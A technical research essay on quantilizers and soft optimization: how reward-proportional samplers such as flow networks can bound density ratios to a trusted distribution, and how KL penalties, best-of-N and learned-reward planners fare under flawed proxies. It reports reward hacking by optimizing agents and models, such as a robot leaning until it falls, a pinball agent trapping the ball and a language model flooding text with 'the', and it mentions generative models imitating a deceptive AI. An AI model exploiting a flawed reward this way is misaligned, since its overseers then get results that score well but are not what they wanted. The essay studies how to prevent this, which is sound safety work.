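Each outcome's learning signal is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so the more common of two equally good outcomes becomes even more likely relative to the other. Suppose outcomes X and Y have reward 1 and probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and outcome W has reward 0 and probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so X and Y both have an advantage of 0.2. Their signals are 0.10 and 0.06, so the ratio of X's probability to Y's grows.

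The argument doesn't fully support the paper's description of collapse as inevitable. As W becomes rarer, the advantages of X and Y shrink toward zero and the drift between them slows. If all outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change.

Sinha and colleagues also describe the result as independent of entropy regularization, but their derivation has no entropy term. With an entropy bonus, the best policy in this model would make X and Y equally likely. Tiapkin and colleagues showed that a flow network's objective is an expected reward with such a bonus.

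A small experiment shows that an entropy bonus isn't always enough in practice. Two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. Following every path equally often would produce the first outcome 83% of the time. By the end of training, GRPO with an entropy bonus produced the first outcome almost every time, even though it had found both early on.

The remedy is to divide each outcome's reward r_i by its current probability p_i. In the idealized model, the score that determines an outcome's probability then changes at the rate r_i − p_i Σ r_k. The rate is zero when p_i = r_i / Σ r_k, so sampling in proportion to reward is a stationary point.

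In practice, the program estimates p_i from an outcome's frequency in a small group of samples. In a large space, 16 sampled molecules will often all be different, so each has an estimated frequency of 1/16. Every reward then grows by the same factor, which GRPO removes when it normalizes rewards within the group. The correction therefore penalizes repeated outcomes but can't distinguish a slightly too common molecule from a slightly too rare one. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are noisy in large spaces.

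They tested the method against GRPO and FlowRL on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model proposes hypotheses that fit some data and the full set of valid answers is known. These are the shares of valid answers recovered:

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Genetic interactions | 10% | 11% | 61% |

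FlowRL covered fewer valid answers than GRPO on two tasks and barely more on the third. On a two-dimensional grid, both concentrated on a single mode. These tests come from the developers of a competing method, but they measure coverage directly and do not support the idea that FlowRL's training objective prevents collapse.

In drug design, Sinha and colleagues compared their method with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, limiting each to 10,000 reward evaluations. Their method found 7,371 distinct molecules scoring above 0.80, while REINVENT found 5,695. Above 0.85, the counts were 1,580 and 418, respectively. These counts include all distinct molecules, even those that closely resemble each other.

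## Turning a reward-proportional sampler into a quantilizer

Some language-model studies already use targets that resemble a quantilizer's. FlowRL's starting target and the one Wang and colleagues use both reweight a reference model by reward. A quantilizer also reweights a trusted distribution, but it limits how much more likely any option can become. A designer can build that limit into a flow network's reward.

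### A reward with a built-in limit

Write γ(x) for the base probability of plan x. Choose a weight w(x) between 0 and 1 that rises with the plan's utility, and train the sampler on

R(x) = γ(x) · w(x).

The partition function is then W = Σ γ(x) w(x), which is the average weight of a plan drawn from the base distribution. A perfectly trained sampler draws x with probability γ(x) w(x) / W, so its density ratio to the base distribution is

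w(x) / W ≤ 1/W.

Effective q is one divided by the largest density ratio, so it is at least W, the average weight under the base distribution. It equals W if some plan that the base distribution can produce has weight 1. Taylor's quantilizer is the special case of this soft quantilization in which w is 1 above a utility cut-off and 0 below it, and may be a fraction at the cut-off.

The effective-q figures that follow are calculations from these definitions, not measurements from any study. Here are four plans in order of increasing utility:

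| Plan | Base probability | Weight | Product | Sampler's probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.86 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 3.57 |

The products add up to 0.28, so the effective q is 0.28 and no plan is more than 3.57 times as likely as under the base distribution. The expected hidden cost is therefore also at most 3.57 times as high.

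A designer can estimate W before training by drawing plans from the base distribution and averaging their weights. If W is about 0.01, 10,000 draws give a standard error of at most about 10% of W. Such an estimate is unusual for a flow network, whose partition function is normally intractable.

Training takes the logarithm of the reward, so plans below the cut-off need a small positive weight. With W at 0.01, a weight of one millionth gives all of those plans together at most 0.0001 of the probability. Plans that the base distribution never produces are more dangerous, because any positive probability for one of them makes the density ratio infinite. A neural network gives every permitted step some probability, so the construction steps have to rule such plans out.

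Designers also have to apply the inverse temperature β to the weight alone. Suppose the base distribution gives one plan a probability of 0.1 and 900 others 0.001 each, and all have weight 1. Squaring the whole reward (β = 2) makes the common plan 9.2 times as likely as under the base distribution, although it is no better than the rest. Squaring only the weight leaves the probabilities in this example unchanged. In general it lowers W, and the drop measures how much of the guarantee the designer has given up.

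### Why softness alone gives no useful limit

The more common choice is an exponential target, γ(x) · exp(U(x)/T), where U is the utility and T is a temperature. Exactly maximizing expected utility minus T times the KL divergence from the base distribution would give this target. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback already includes a penalty of this kind. Every plan keeps some probability under the exponential target, but the density ratio can still be enormous.

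Take plans made of 100 yes-or-no parts, with a uniform base distribution, utility equal to the number of ones, and T = 1. The average of exp(U) under the base distribution is ((1 + e)/2)¹⁰⁰, because the parts are independent. The largest density ratio belongs to the plan with 100 ones:

e¹⁰⁰ / ((1 + e)/2)¹⁰⁰ = (2e/(1 + e))¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶.

The effective q is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the cost bound allows an expected hidden cost about 3 × 10¹⁶ times that of the base distribution. The sampler would almost never draw that plan, but the expected cost could still be high if the plan's hidden cost is large enough. Even a typical draw, with 73 ones, is about 60,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

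Capping the exponential solves the problem. The weight min(1, exp(U − 60)) stops rising at 60 ones, and its average under the base distribution is 0.04. The table compares it with hard cut-offs:

| Distribution | Average number of ones | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform base | 50 | 1 |
| Exponential, capped at 60 ones | 60.5 | 25 |
| Best 4% of the base distribution | 60.7 | 25 |
| All plans with at least 71 ones | 71.6 | 62,000 |
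| Exponential, no cap | 73.1 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

The last two rows both have a KL divergence from the base distribution of about 11, so a limit on average divergence doesn't distinguish them, even though their worst-case guarantees differ by a factor of 500 billion. The uncapped sampler has the weaker guarantee and gains only 1.5 ones.

An exponential target is much safer when the highest reward is common. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and β is 15, as in FlowRL's initial target. The largest density ratio is almost exactly one divided by the share of correct answers under the reference model. If that model is right 10% of the time, effective q is 0.1. The length-dependent loss that Zhu and colleagues eventually used doesn't keep this property.

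### How training errors change the limit

If the log-imbalance of every trajectory is at most c in size, every plan's probability is within a factor exp(2c) of its target, as the section on proofs showed. The target itself is at most 1/q times the base probability, so the sampler's density ratio is at most

exp(2c) / q.

For a target with q = 0.01, the guarantee weakens like this:

| c | Loss c² | Largest density ratio | Effective q |
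|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 111 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 272 | 0.0037 |
| 1 | 1 | 739 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 4 | 5,460 | 0.00018 |

The bound exp(c)/Ẑ also holds and can be tighter. The designer can compute it by reading the learned estimate Ẑ from the trained network. With c = 1 and Ẑ = 0.01, the bound is 272 instead of 739.

A small total variation distance from the quantilizer does not guarantee a small density ratio to the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution is uniform over a million plans and q is 0.01. The quantilizer draws each of the best 10,000 plans with probability 0.0001, which is 100 times its base probability. If a sampler differs from the quantilizer only by moving 1% of the total probability to a single plan, the total variation distance between them is only about 0.01, but that plan's density ratio is about 10,000.

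The favoured plan could hand the task to a maximizer. MIRI raises this objection to agents that accept any good enough plan, because building a maximizer is an effective way to reach a threshold. It answers that a quantilizer avoids delegating if delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. With a base probability of one in a million and q = 0.01, an exact quantilizer would delegate at most once in 10,000 decisions. The disturbed sampler would delegate about once in 100.

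With a total variation distance of t, a plan x's density ratio can rise by as much as t/γ(x). For the plans with 100 yes-or-no parts, guaranteeing that no ratio rises from 100 to more than 200 would require t to be below 8 × 10⁻²⁹, which no test based on samples could establish.

Mode collapse weakens the guarantee in the same way. If the sampler covers only 1% of the top set, it draws each of 100 plans with probability 0.01. Each plan then has a density ratio of 10,000, so the effective q is 0.0001 instead of the nominal 0.01. The total variation distance is 0.99, yet the worst density ratio is about the same as after moving 1% of the probability to one plan. The reverse KL divergence, which many training methods minimize, is only 4.6.

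The harm from this collapse depends on which plans survive. If the surviving 1% were chosen at random from the top set, the expected hidden cost, averaged over possible selections, would equal that of the full quantilizer. But training tends to settle on plans that are easy to find or that score highest, and these may be the ones that exploit a flaw in the utility function.

This kind of collapse is easier to detect here than in most applications because the designer can estimate W separately. A sampler that covers 1% of the top set perfectly has zero loss on its own draws and an estimate Ẑ of 0.0001, but draws from the base distribution show that the correct value is 0.01. Comparing the two values would not reveal the single overweighted plan, though, because that error hardly affects the totals.

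### Taylor's optimality theorem

Staying within a density ratio of 1/q limits hidden cost for any sampler. Taylor also proved that no strategy can have both a higher expected utility than the quantilizer and as low a worst-case expected cost, if all we know about the hidden cost is that it is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution. The commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the idea of keeping a policy close to a safe one.

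Carey gives a proof that works in two steps. Take any strategy S, and let a* be the action whose probability it raises most, by a factor of 1/q. An adversary could place the entire hidden cost on a*, setting it to k/γ(a*) there and to zero elsewhere. The average cost under the base distribution is then k, as required, and the expected cost under S is

S(a*) · k/γ(a*) = k/q.

The worst-case cost depends only on the largest density ratio, meaning the largest ratio of an action's probability under the strategy to its base probability. Among strategies that keep this ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer gets the most utility, because it raises the best actions to that limit, then the next best, until it has used up all its probability.

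The disadvantage of soft quantilization is that it gives some probability to plans below the cut-off. In the example with 100 parts, the capped exponential averaged 60.5 ones and the hard cut-off averaged 60.7 at the same effective q, so the loss can be small. The advantage is that the network learns from a reward that changes gradually instead of jumping at a threshold.

The theorem also shows why a sampler must remain random. Many algorithms combine imitation and optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two, which leads them to a single best action. Carey points out that when the number of actions approaches a continuum, a single action has no base probability, so its possible hidden cost has no limit. With a million equally likely plans, always choosing the same one corresponds to an effective q of one in a million.

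### When quantilizing beats imitating or maximizing

Carey put the theorem into a wider framework called the robust reward problem. An agent's true performance is U(a) + I(a), where U is the explicit reward the designer wrote down and I is an implicit reward the agent doesn't know. The agent also has a distribution D of human demonstrations, which serves as γ. Carey calls the demonstrations k-adequate if the average of I under D is at least −k. This means the designer may have left something important out of U, but the demonstrators must mostly get it right. The aim is to find the strategy with the best guaranteed performance over every implicit reward for which the demonstrations are k-adequate.

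The answer depends on how good and how bad the implicit reward can be:

| Implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most b, no lower limit | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average U − k/q − (1 − q)b/q |
| At least −b, no upper limit | Imitating or maximizing | The better of average U under D − k and highest U − b |
| No limit either way | Imitating | Average U under D − k |

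Taylor's setting is the first row with b = 0. A positive b weakens the guarantee because hidden benefits in some demonstrations can mask hidden harms in others. With q = 0.1 and k = 1, raising b from 0 to 1 increases the deduction from 10 to 19.

In the second row, losses have a floor. If no plan with 100 parts can lose more than 5 points, choosing the plan with 100 ones guarantees 95, so there is no reason to choose a less optimized plan. In the last row, any departure from the demonstrations can be disastrous. A strategy other than D must take some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. If the first action carries a huge loss and the second a huge gain, balanced so that the average under D stays the same, the strategy's average loss can be made arbitrarily large while the demonstrations still look adequate.

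Quantilization therefore suits fewer tasks than the cost bound suggests. It suits those where the omitted considerations can make a plan much worse than it looks but not much better. A plan that prevents accidents nobody thought to score, for example, would be much better than it looks. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games, where the ratios of separate decisions multiply.

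Even in the favourable case, somebody has to choose q. For the plans with 100 parts and a non-negative hidden cost, these are the guaranteed scores of hard quantilizers, computed as average utility minus k/q:

| q | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 49.9 | 49.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.5 | 53.8 | 52.0 | 34.0 |
| 0.04 | 58.2 | 35.7 | −189 |
| 0.01 | 53.3 | −36.7 | −937 |

Of these four settings, the best q is 0.04 when the base distribution's average hidden cost is 0.1, 0.5 when it is 1, and plain imitation when it is 10. A tenfold error in estimating k can therefore lead to choosing a q that is worse than no optimization. An error in the sampler's effective q is similarly harmful. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to the exact quantilizer, while a trained one only approximates it and learns about the base distribution from samples.

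*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a proposal from a training programme for alignment researchers, would use a generalization bound on the learned utility function to set q. The less reliable that function is, the less the agent would optimize it.

### The rejection-sampling objection

The direct way to quantilize is to draw plans from the base distribution and reject the weaker ones. This also works with soft weights and needs no training. If each plan x is accepted with probability w(x), the accepted plans follow γ(x) w(x) / W exactly, with no training error or missing modes. Each accepted plan takes 1/W draws on average, or 25 for the capped exponential above.

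*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes an even simpler version, which draws N = 1/q plans from a generative model and returns the best. This also stays within the limit, because it can return x only if at least one of the N draws was x, and the chance of that is at most N · γ(x).

A learned sampler therefore replaces ten draws when q is 0.1 and a hundred when q is 0.01. Rejection sampling becomes impractical when q is one in a million, but the guarantee then allows up to a million times the base distribution's hidden cost. On this view, a learned sampler saves a lot of computation only when q is so small that the guarantee is weak.

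*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also questions how much power quantilization adds. Choosing the best of 1/q plans supplies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is about 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and 20 bits at q = 10⁻⁶. According to the post, this small gain is unlikely to compete with training a larger model for longer. The post also argues that a small q selects stranger outputs from a generative model. For example, a model asked for an excellent biologist's plan may imitate a biologist more capable than any who exists, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

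One reply is that a trained network can save evaluations if people use the sampler often enough. Training a flow network for molecules may take 100,000 evaluations, which would yield about 1,000 exact draws by rejection sampling at q = 0.01, so the network starts to save evaluations only after that many draws. A single network that handles many tasks and serves millions of requests could easily save more evaluations than its training used, even at a moderate q. A commenter on the post similarly suggests training a student model on the filtered outputs, but thinks an unsafe base distribution is a more serious problem than the computation needed for filtering.

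Another reply is that the guarantee depends on k/q, not on q alone. If the base distribution caused a catastrophe once in a trillion draws, a q of one in a million would still keep the risk to at most one in a million. But confirming such a low rate by sampling would take trillions of draws, so this reply works only if there is some other reason to trust the base distribution that much.

The best reply may be to combine the two methods. The network proposes plans, and a rejection step enforces the limit. Choose a cap B, and accept a trajectory τ that ends at x with probability

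min(1, B · γ(x) · P_B(τ|x) / P_F(τ)),

where P_F and P_B are its forward and backward probabilities under the network. Let A be the share of trajectories that pass. An accepted trajectory then has probability at most B · γ(x) · P_B(τ|x) / A. Adding up over all the trajectories to x, as in the earlier proofs, gives a density ratio of at most B/A for every plan, including plans that have never come up in a test.

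With B = 100, this step repairs the sampler that gave one plan an extra 1% of the probability. That plan now passes about once in every 100 times it is proposed, A is 0.99, and no density ratio exceeds 101. The sampler needs 1.01 proposals for each accepted plan, while drawing from the base distribution would take 100. For the sampler that collapsed onto 1% of the top set, only 1% of proposals pass, so the limit on the density ratio is 100/0.01 = 10,000, which correctly reflects an effective q of 0.0001.

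The rejection step can't restore lost modes, but it makes an otherwise hidden failure measurable as a low acceptance rate. It requires the exact base probability of each proposed plan, which we can compute from a language model for its own text but not from a collection of human demonstrations.

### Proposals for flow-network agents

Researchers have suggested several times that flow networks could make AI systems safer, usually without mentioning a base distribution. The ethics statement of *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) suggests that diverse sampling can help prevent overfitting to a misspecified target and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to sample varied chains of reasoning about images, and makes the stronger claim in a figure caption that the resulting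 diversity will "inherently prevent reward hacking".

Sampling in proportion to reward doesn't have that property. Suppose 10,000 sound plans each have reward 1 and a flawed proxy gives one bad plan a reward of 90,000. A perfect sampler draws the bad plan 90% of the time. If the base distribution were uniform, weights were capped at 1, and every sound plan had weight 1, the sampler would draw the bad plan at most about once in 10,000 times. This protection depends on both the cap and the number of acceptable alternatives. If the weights were instead proportional to the flawed reward, the bad plan would get weight 1, the others almost none, and effective q would fall to about 0.0001.

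Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent flow networks, has proposed a different role for them. His blog post *AI Scientists* outlines AI systems that propose scientific theories but have no goals and don't act in the world. It adds that the approach may also give quantitative guarantees for systems that do act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops this into a plan for a "Scientist AI", in which one part generates theories that explain the data and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. The paper suggests flow-network objectives, among other methods, for training a network to sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability.

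The sampler draws theories rather than plans, so the safety argument differs from Taylor's. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, the system should report a substantial probability of harm instead of picking one theory arbitrarily. The paper likens this difference to the one between matching a reward and maximizing it. It acknowledges that researchers have so far tried these inference methods only on theories short enough for fairly small networks. By May 2026, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio was describing the core of the Scientist AI as a predictor that outputs the probability of a statement, trained on an objective whose minimum is the Bayesian answer.

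Such a predictor could also restrain a separate agent. Bengio (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, analyses a guardrail that rejects any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail addresses the same worry as quantilization, but it needs good predictions of harm instead of the trusted distribution over actions that a quantilizer needs.

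Some similar-sounding work has little to do with quantilizers. *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) represents uncertain rewards by their quantiles so that the sampler can account for risk. The p-quantile variant of *QGFN* uses predicted rewards to make the sampler greedier. *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (2023) shows that a flow network that follows each trajectory with probability proportional to the trajectory's reward matches an established game-theory model of imperfect players, who choose each strategy in proportion to its expected payoff. This is a form of soft choice, but it too lacks a limit relative to a trusted distribution.

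The closest thing to a test is a planner for companion chatbots, described in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026). Picano and Niyato simulated users who may become so dependent on a chatbot that it displaces their human relationships. At each turn the chatbot chooses among five kinds of reply, from reinforcing companionship to redirecting the user toward other people. A flow network learns to sample plans of up to seven replies, with a reward equal to the probability of avoiding harm times the exponential of the plan's total utility.

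A check independent of the network allows a reply only if some continuation keeps the probability of harm below a set tolerance under all three candidate models of the user. The chatbot then uses the allowed reply with the highest probability under the network, rather than sampling one. The network is useful here because it quickly adds up the value of many possible futures.

The network approximated its target well. With seven-reply plans and a tolerance of 5%, it chose the same reply as an exact calculation 93% of the time, and its distribution over complete plans was 0.018 from the exact one in total variation. Harm occurred in one of 600 simulated conversations (0.17%), compared with two (0.33%) for the exact calculation. With two-reply plans, the harm rate was 2.7%, the same as for a simple filter that considered only the latest message and the risk at the next turn.

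These results support using a flow network as a fast planner, but they don't test quantilization, because there is no trusted base distribution and the safety bound comes from the separate check. If all plans were permitted and equally safe, the target distribution would make the most useful seven-reply plan only 11 times as likely as a uniform choice would. The measured total variation distance of 0.018 limits the trained network's worst case much less tightly. Since there are 78,125 such plans, that distance would allow the network to make one of them about 1,400 times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

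Work that starts from quantilization has considered other kinds of learning. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* argues that it would be easy to design training objectives that push a learned planner toward soft optimization. *Scalable Soft Optimization* is a project plan for assessing quantilization-based methods in deep reinforcement learning. The theory for flow networks is nearly complete, since the pointwise bound in *EvoSteer* covers a reweighted reference policy, and capping the weights gives the soft-quantilization target. But nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a flow network on such a target and measures the network's largest density ratio to the base distribution.

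## Experiments on optimizing an imperfect reward

Most evidence on how a flow network trained on a quantilizer's target would handle a wrong reward comes from related methods. Researchers have tested quantilizers in small games, KL penalties and best-of-N selection in language models, and a sampling-based planner on simulated robots. One group trained a flow network to schedule computations using a faulty reward, but dealt with the faults by checking candidates against a better measure.

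### Quantilizers in small games

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains an early test, on a grid of 25 tiles. A corrupt tile has a displayed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles are worth 0.9, and empty tiles are worth 0.1. The quantilizing agent explores the grid, picks at random among the tiles whose displayed reward is at least δ, and stays on the one it picked. Its rivals were Q-learning, which nearly always takes the action it values most, and a softmax version, which takes better-valued actions more often but keeps trying the others. These are the average true rewards over 100 runs:

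| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With four goals, an even choice among the five high tiles would earn 0.72, close to the results. With one goal, an even choice would earn 0.45 at all three thresholds. The agent came fairly close to that at δ = 0.2 but earned much less at the higher thresholds. The gap between its displayed and true rewards implies that it spent about 46% of its time on the corrupt tile at δ = 0.2, 81% at δ = 0.5 and 93% at δ = 0.8. At the two higher thresholds, then, the working agent did not choose evenly, although its definition requires it to.

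The paper explains the softmax agent's failure with an example in which many actions lead to a corrupt state and only one leads to a sound state, so an agent that randomizes over actions mostly ends up in the corrupt state. A flow network's backward policy corrects for the number of routes, so an exact network would avoid this bias. It would still favour the corrupt state to the extent that that state's reward is higher.

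Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three harder tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Position to the right | −1 for every time step taken |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

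Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the demonstrations by proxy reward and training a network to imitate the top fraction q, with q set to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learners that maximized the proxy. The reinforcement learners exploited the proxy on every task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

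The quantilizers got higher true rewards than the maximizers on all three tasks. On Hopper, quantilizing with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. On the other two tasks, imitation did somewhat better than quantilizing. The abstract's statement that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

Carey's theory gave the most reason to expect success on Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the quantilizer's guarantee applies. The quantilizer did poorly there, perhaps partly because the top 1% of 380 games is only about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations for Hopper. On Hopper, the demonstrations with the most forward lean also had higher true rewards, so ranking by the proxy picked out better examples to copy. The Hopper networks also executed the average of their predicted movements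 instead of drawing one at random, and the 1/q bound doesn't cover such a policy. The Hopper result, the best in the study, therefore shows the value of filtering demonstrations but provides little evidence about the bound.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers of language models usually use a KL penalty to limit how far training moves a model from its base model. As the previous section explained, the best policy under this penalty is the exponential target, γ(x) · exp(U(x)/T). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, points out that when the proxy misranks two samples that are equally likely under the base model, this target makes the worse one more likely.

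Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty limits the effect of errors in a proxy reward. They wrote the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The answer depends on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of X exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

Suppose the error under the base model exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. It exceeds a million about once in 10¹⁸ draws. A policy that raises the probability of these extreme outcomes to one in 10,000, and otherwise copies the base model, increases the average error from 1.5 to about 150. Its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.003. Raising the probability of even rarer outcomes instead can produce the same increase with a smaller divergence.

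Kwa and colleagues proved that this is possible with any heavy-tailed proxy reward. A policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero. If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base model can't have a much higher average utility, so the penalty permits unlimited growth in proxy reward with almost no gain in true utility.

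Other limits give very different results in this example. The chi-squared divergence averages the density ratio minus 1 over the policy's draws, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio.

| Measure of departure from the base model | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.003 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 10¹⁰ |
| Largest density ratio | 10¹⁴ |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have to keep the last number at 100 or less, which would limit the average error to at most about 7.

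Light-tailed errors do less harm. If the error has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.003 can raise its average by at most 0.08. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent, and the utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, if both are normal and the utility has twice the error's standard deviation, 80% of any increase in the average score is an increase in true utility. A very high score then usually comes from high utility plus a smaller favorable error, whereas under heavy tails it usually comes from one enormous error.

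This affects quantilizers too. Another theorem by Kwa and colleagues covers random selection among outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true utility and has sufficiently heavier tails, the average true utility falls back toward the base level as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's hidden harm stays within the 1/q bound, but in the limit it takes on that extra risk for no benefit.

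Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N selection, drawing N outcomes and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward, for N from 1 to 65,536. With normal errors, true utility kept rising as N grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at an N of around 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never helped. Best-of-N makes no outcome more than N times as likely as it was before selection, so the peaks correspond to an effective q of about 0.01 to 0.001.

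They also produced the failure in a one-billion-parameter language model. They treated an ordinary reward model as the true utility and formed the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later, its proxy reward passed a billion and "the" dominated its output.

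To test whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked approximately normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but using the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

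These results make the catastrophic case less likely for those two models, but they don't show that the models are safe to optimize. A light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error, and Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails in practice. They note that earlier work found true quality declining under optimization, even though the open reward models in their own tests appear light-tailed. They attribute the decline to errors that depend on quality. For instance, if large errors occur only on mediocre answers, strict selection mostly finds mediocre answers with large errors.

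### Best-of-N and chi-squared limits

Best-of-N is a useful stand-in for a sampler with a soft target. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the known upper bound on its KL divergence from the base model, log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for N = 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses Best-of-Poisson, a variant that chooses the number of candidates at random. At equal average reward, its KL divergence is almost the same as that of the exponential target. This result is for rewards expressed as ranks between 0 and 1, which keeps the density ratio moderate. The ratio can be far more extreme when the target is an exponential of raw scores with heavy-tailed errors.

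Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied best-of-N to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using several base models and an imperfect reward model. As N increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the predicted reward remained high. They also tested a rejection-sampling method that penalizes the chi-squared divergence. With this method, the predicted reward stopped rising beyond a certain N, and accuracy did not decline.

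A commonly used rule thus got worse with more computation, because increasing N also loosens the limit on the density ratio. A sampler with a fixed target avoids this in principle, since drawing more samples doesn't change its distribution. But the problem returns if someone draws many samples and keeps only the highest-scoring one.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, penalize a policy only for the part of its density ratio to the base model that exceeds a cap M. They prove that, under a strong enough penalty, the best policy draws from the top 1/M of the base model's answers, ranked by proxy reward. This policy is Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M. To approximate it, they draw N answers and return a random one from the best N/M, for example from the best 100 of 10,000 when M = 100.

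Their theorem limits how far this policy's win rate falls short of that of a better comparison policy. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

Mε + 1/N + D,

where ε is how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about a pair of answers from the base model, and D measures how much the comparison policy exceeds the cap. In the corresponding bound for best-of-N, N itself multiplies ε, so extra candidates eventually do harm. Here they only improve the approximation.

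The result is purely theoretical. Because a win rate counts a catastrophic answer as just one loss, the result, unlike Taylor's bound, does not cover rare but very harmful outcomes. Sriraman and Block observe that in Huang, Block and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the chi-squared method or needed fewer samples. But choosing N well requires a way to measure true performance.

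A limit on optimization can also reduce performance. In *iADD* (2026), a KL penalty made fine-tuning of an image generator more resistant to reward hacking, but the results were worse than those of the paper's own method without the penalty. The comparison measured reward at equal diversity and diversity at equal reward, so it doesn't show which method would better limit rare harms.

### A planner that searches against learned preferences

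The closest experiment to using a sampler for planning is in *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, November 2026), which studied simulated robots that start from a policy cloned from demonstrations. At each step, the planner makes 256 noisy variations of the cloned policy's plan, scores each with a reward model trained on preference comparisons, and weights it in proportion to exp(score/λ). These are the weights of an exponential target with the noisy plans as the base distribution. The robot then executes the first action of the weighted average plan.

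A lower λ means harder search. The table gives average true returns. "Hard" means λ = 0.01 and "gentle" means λ = 3.

| Method | Running (HalfCheetah) | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
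| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, chi-squared weights | 364 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

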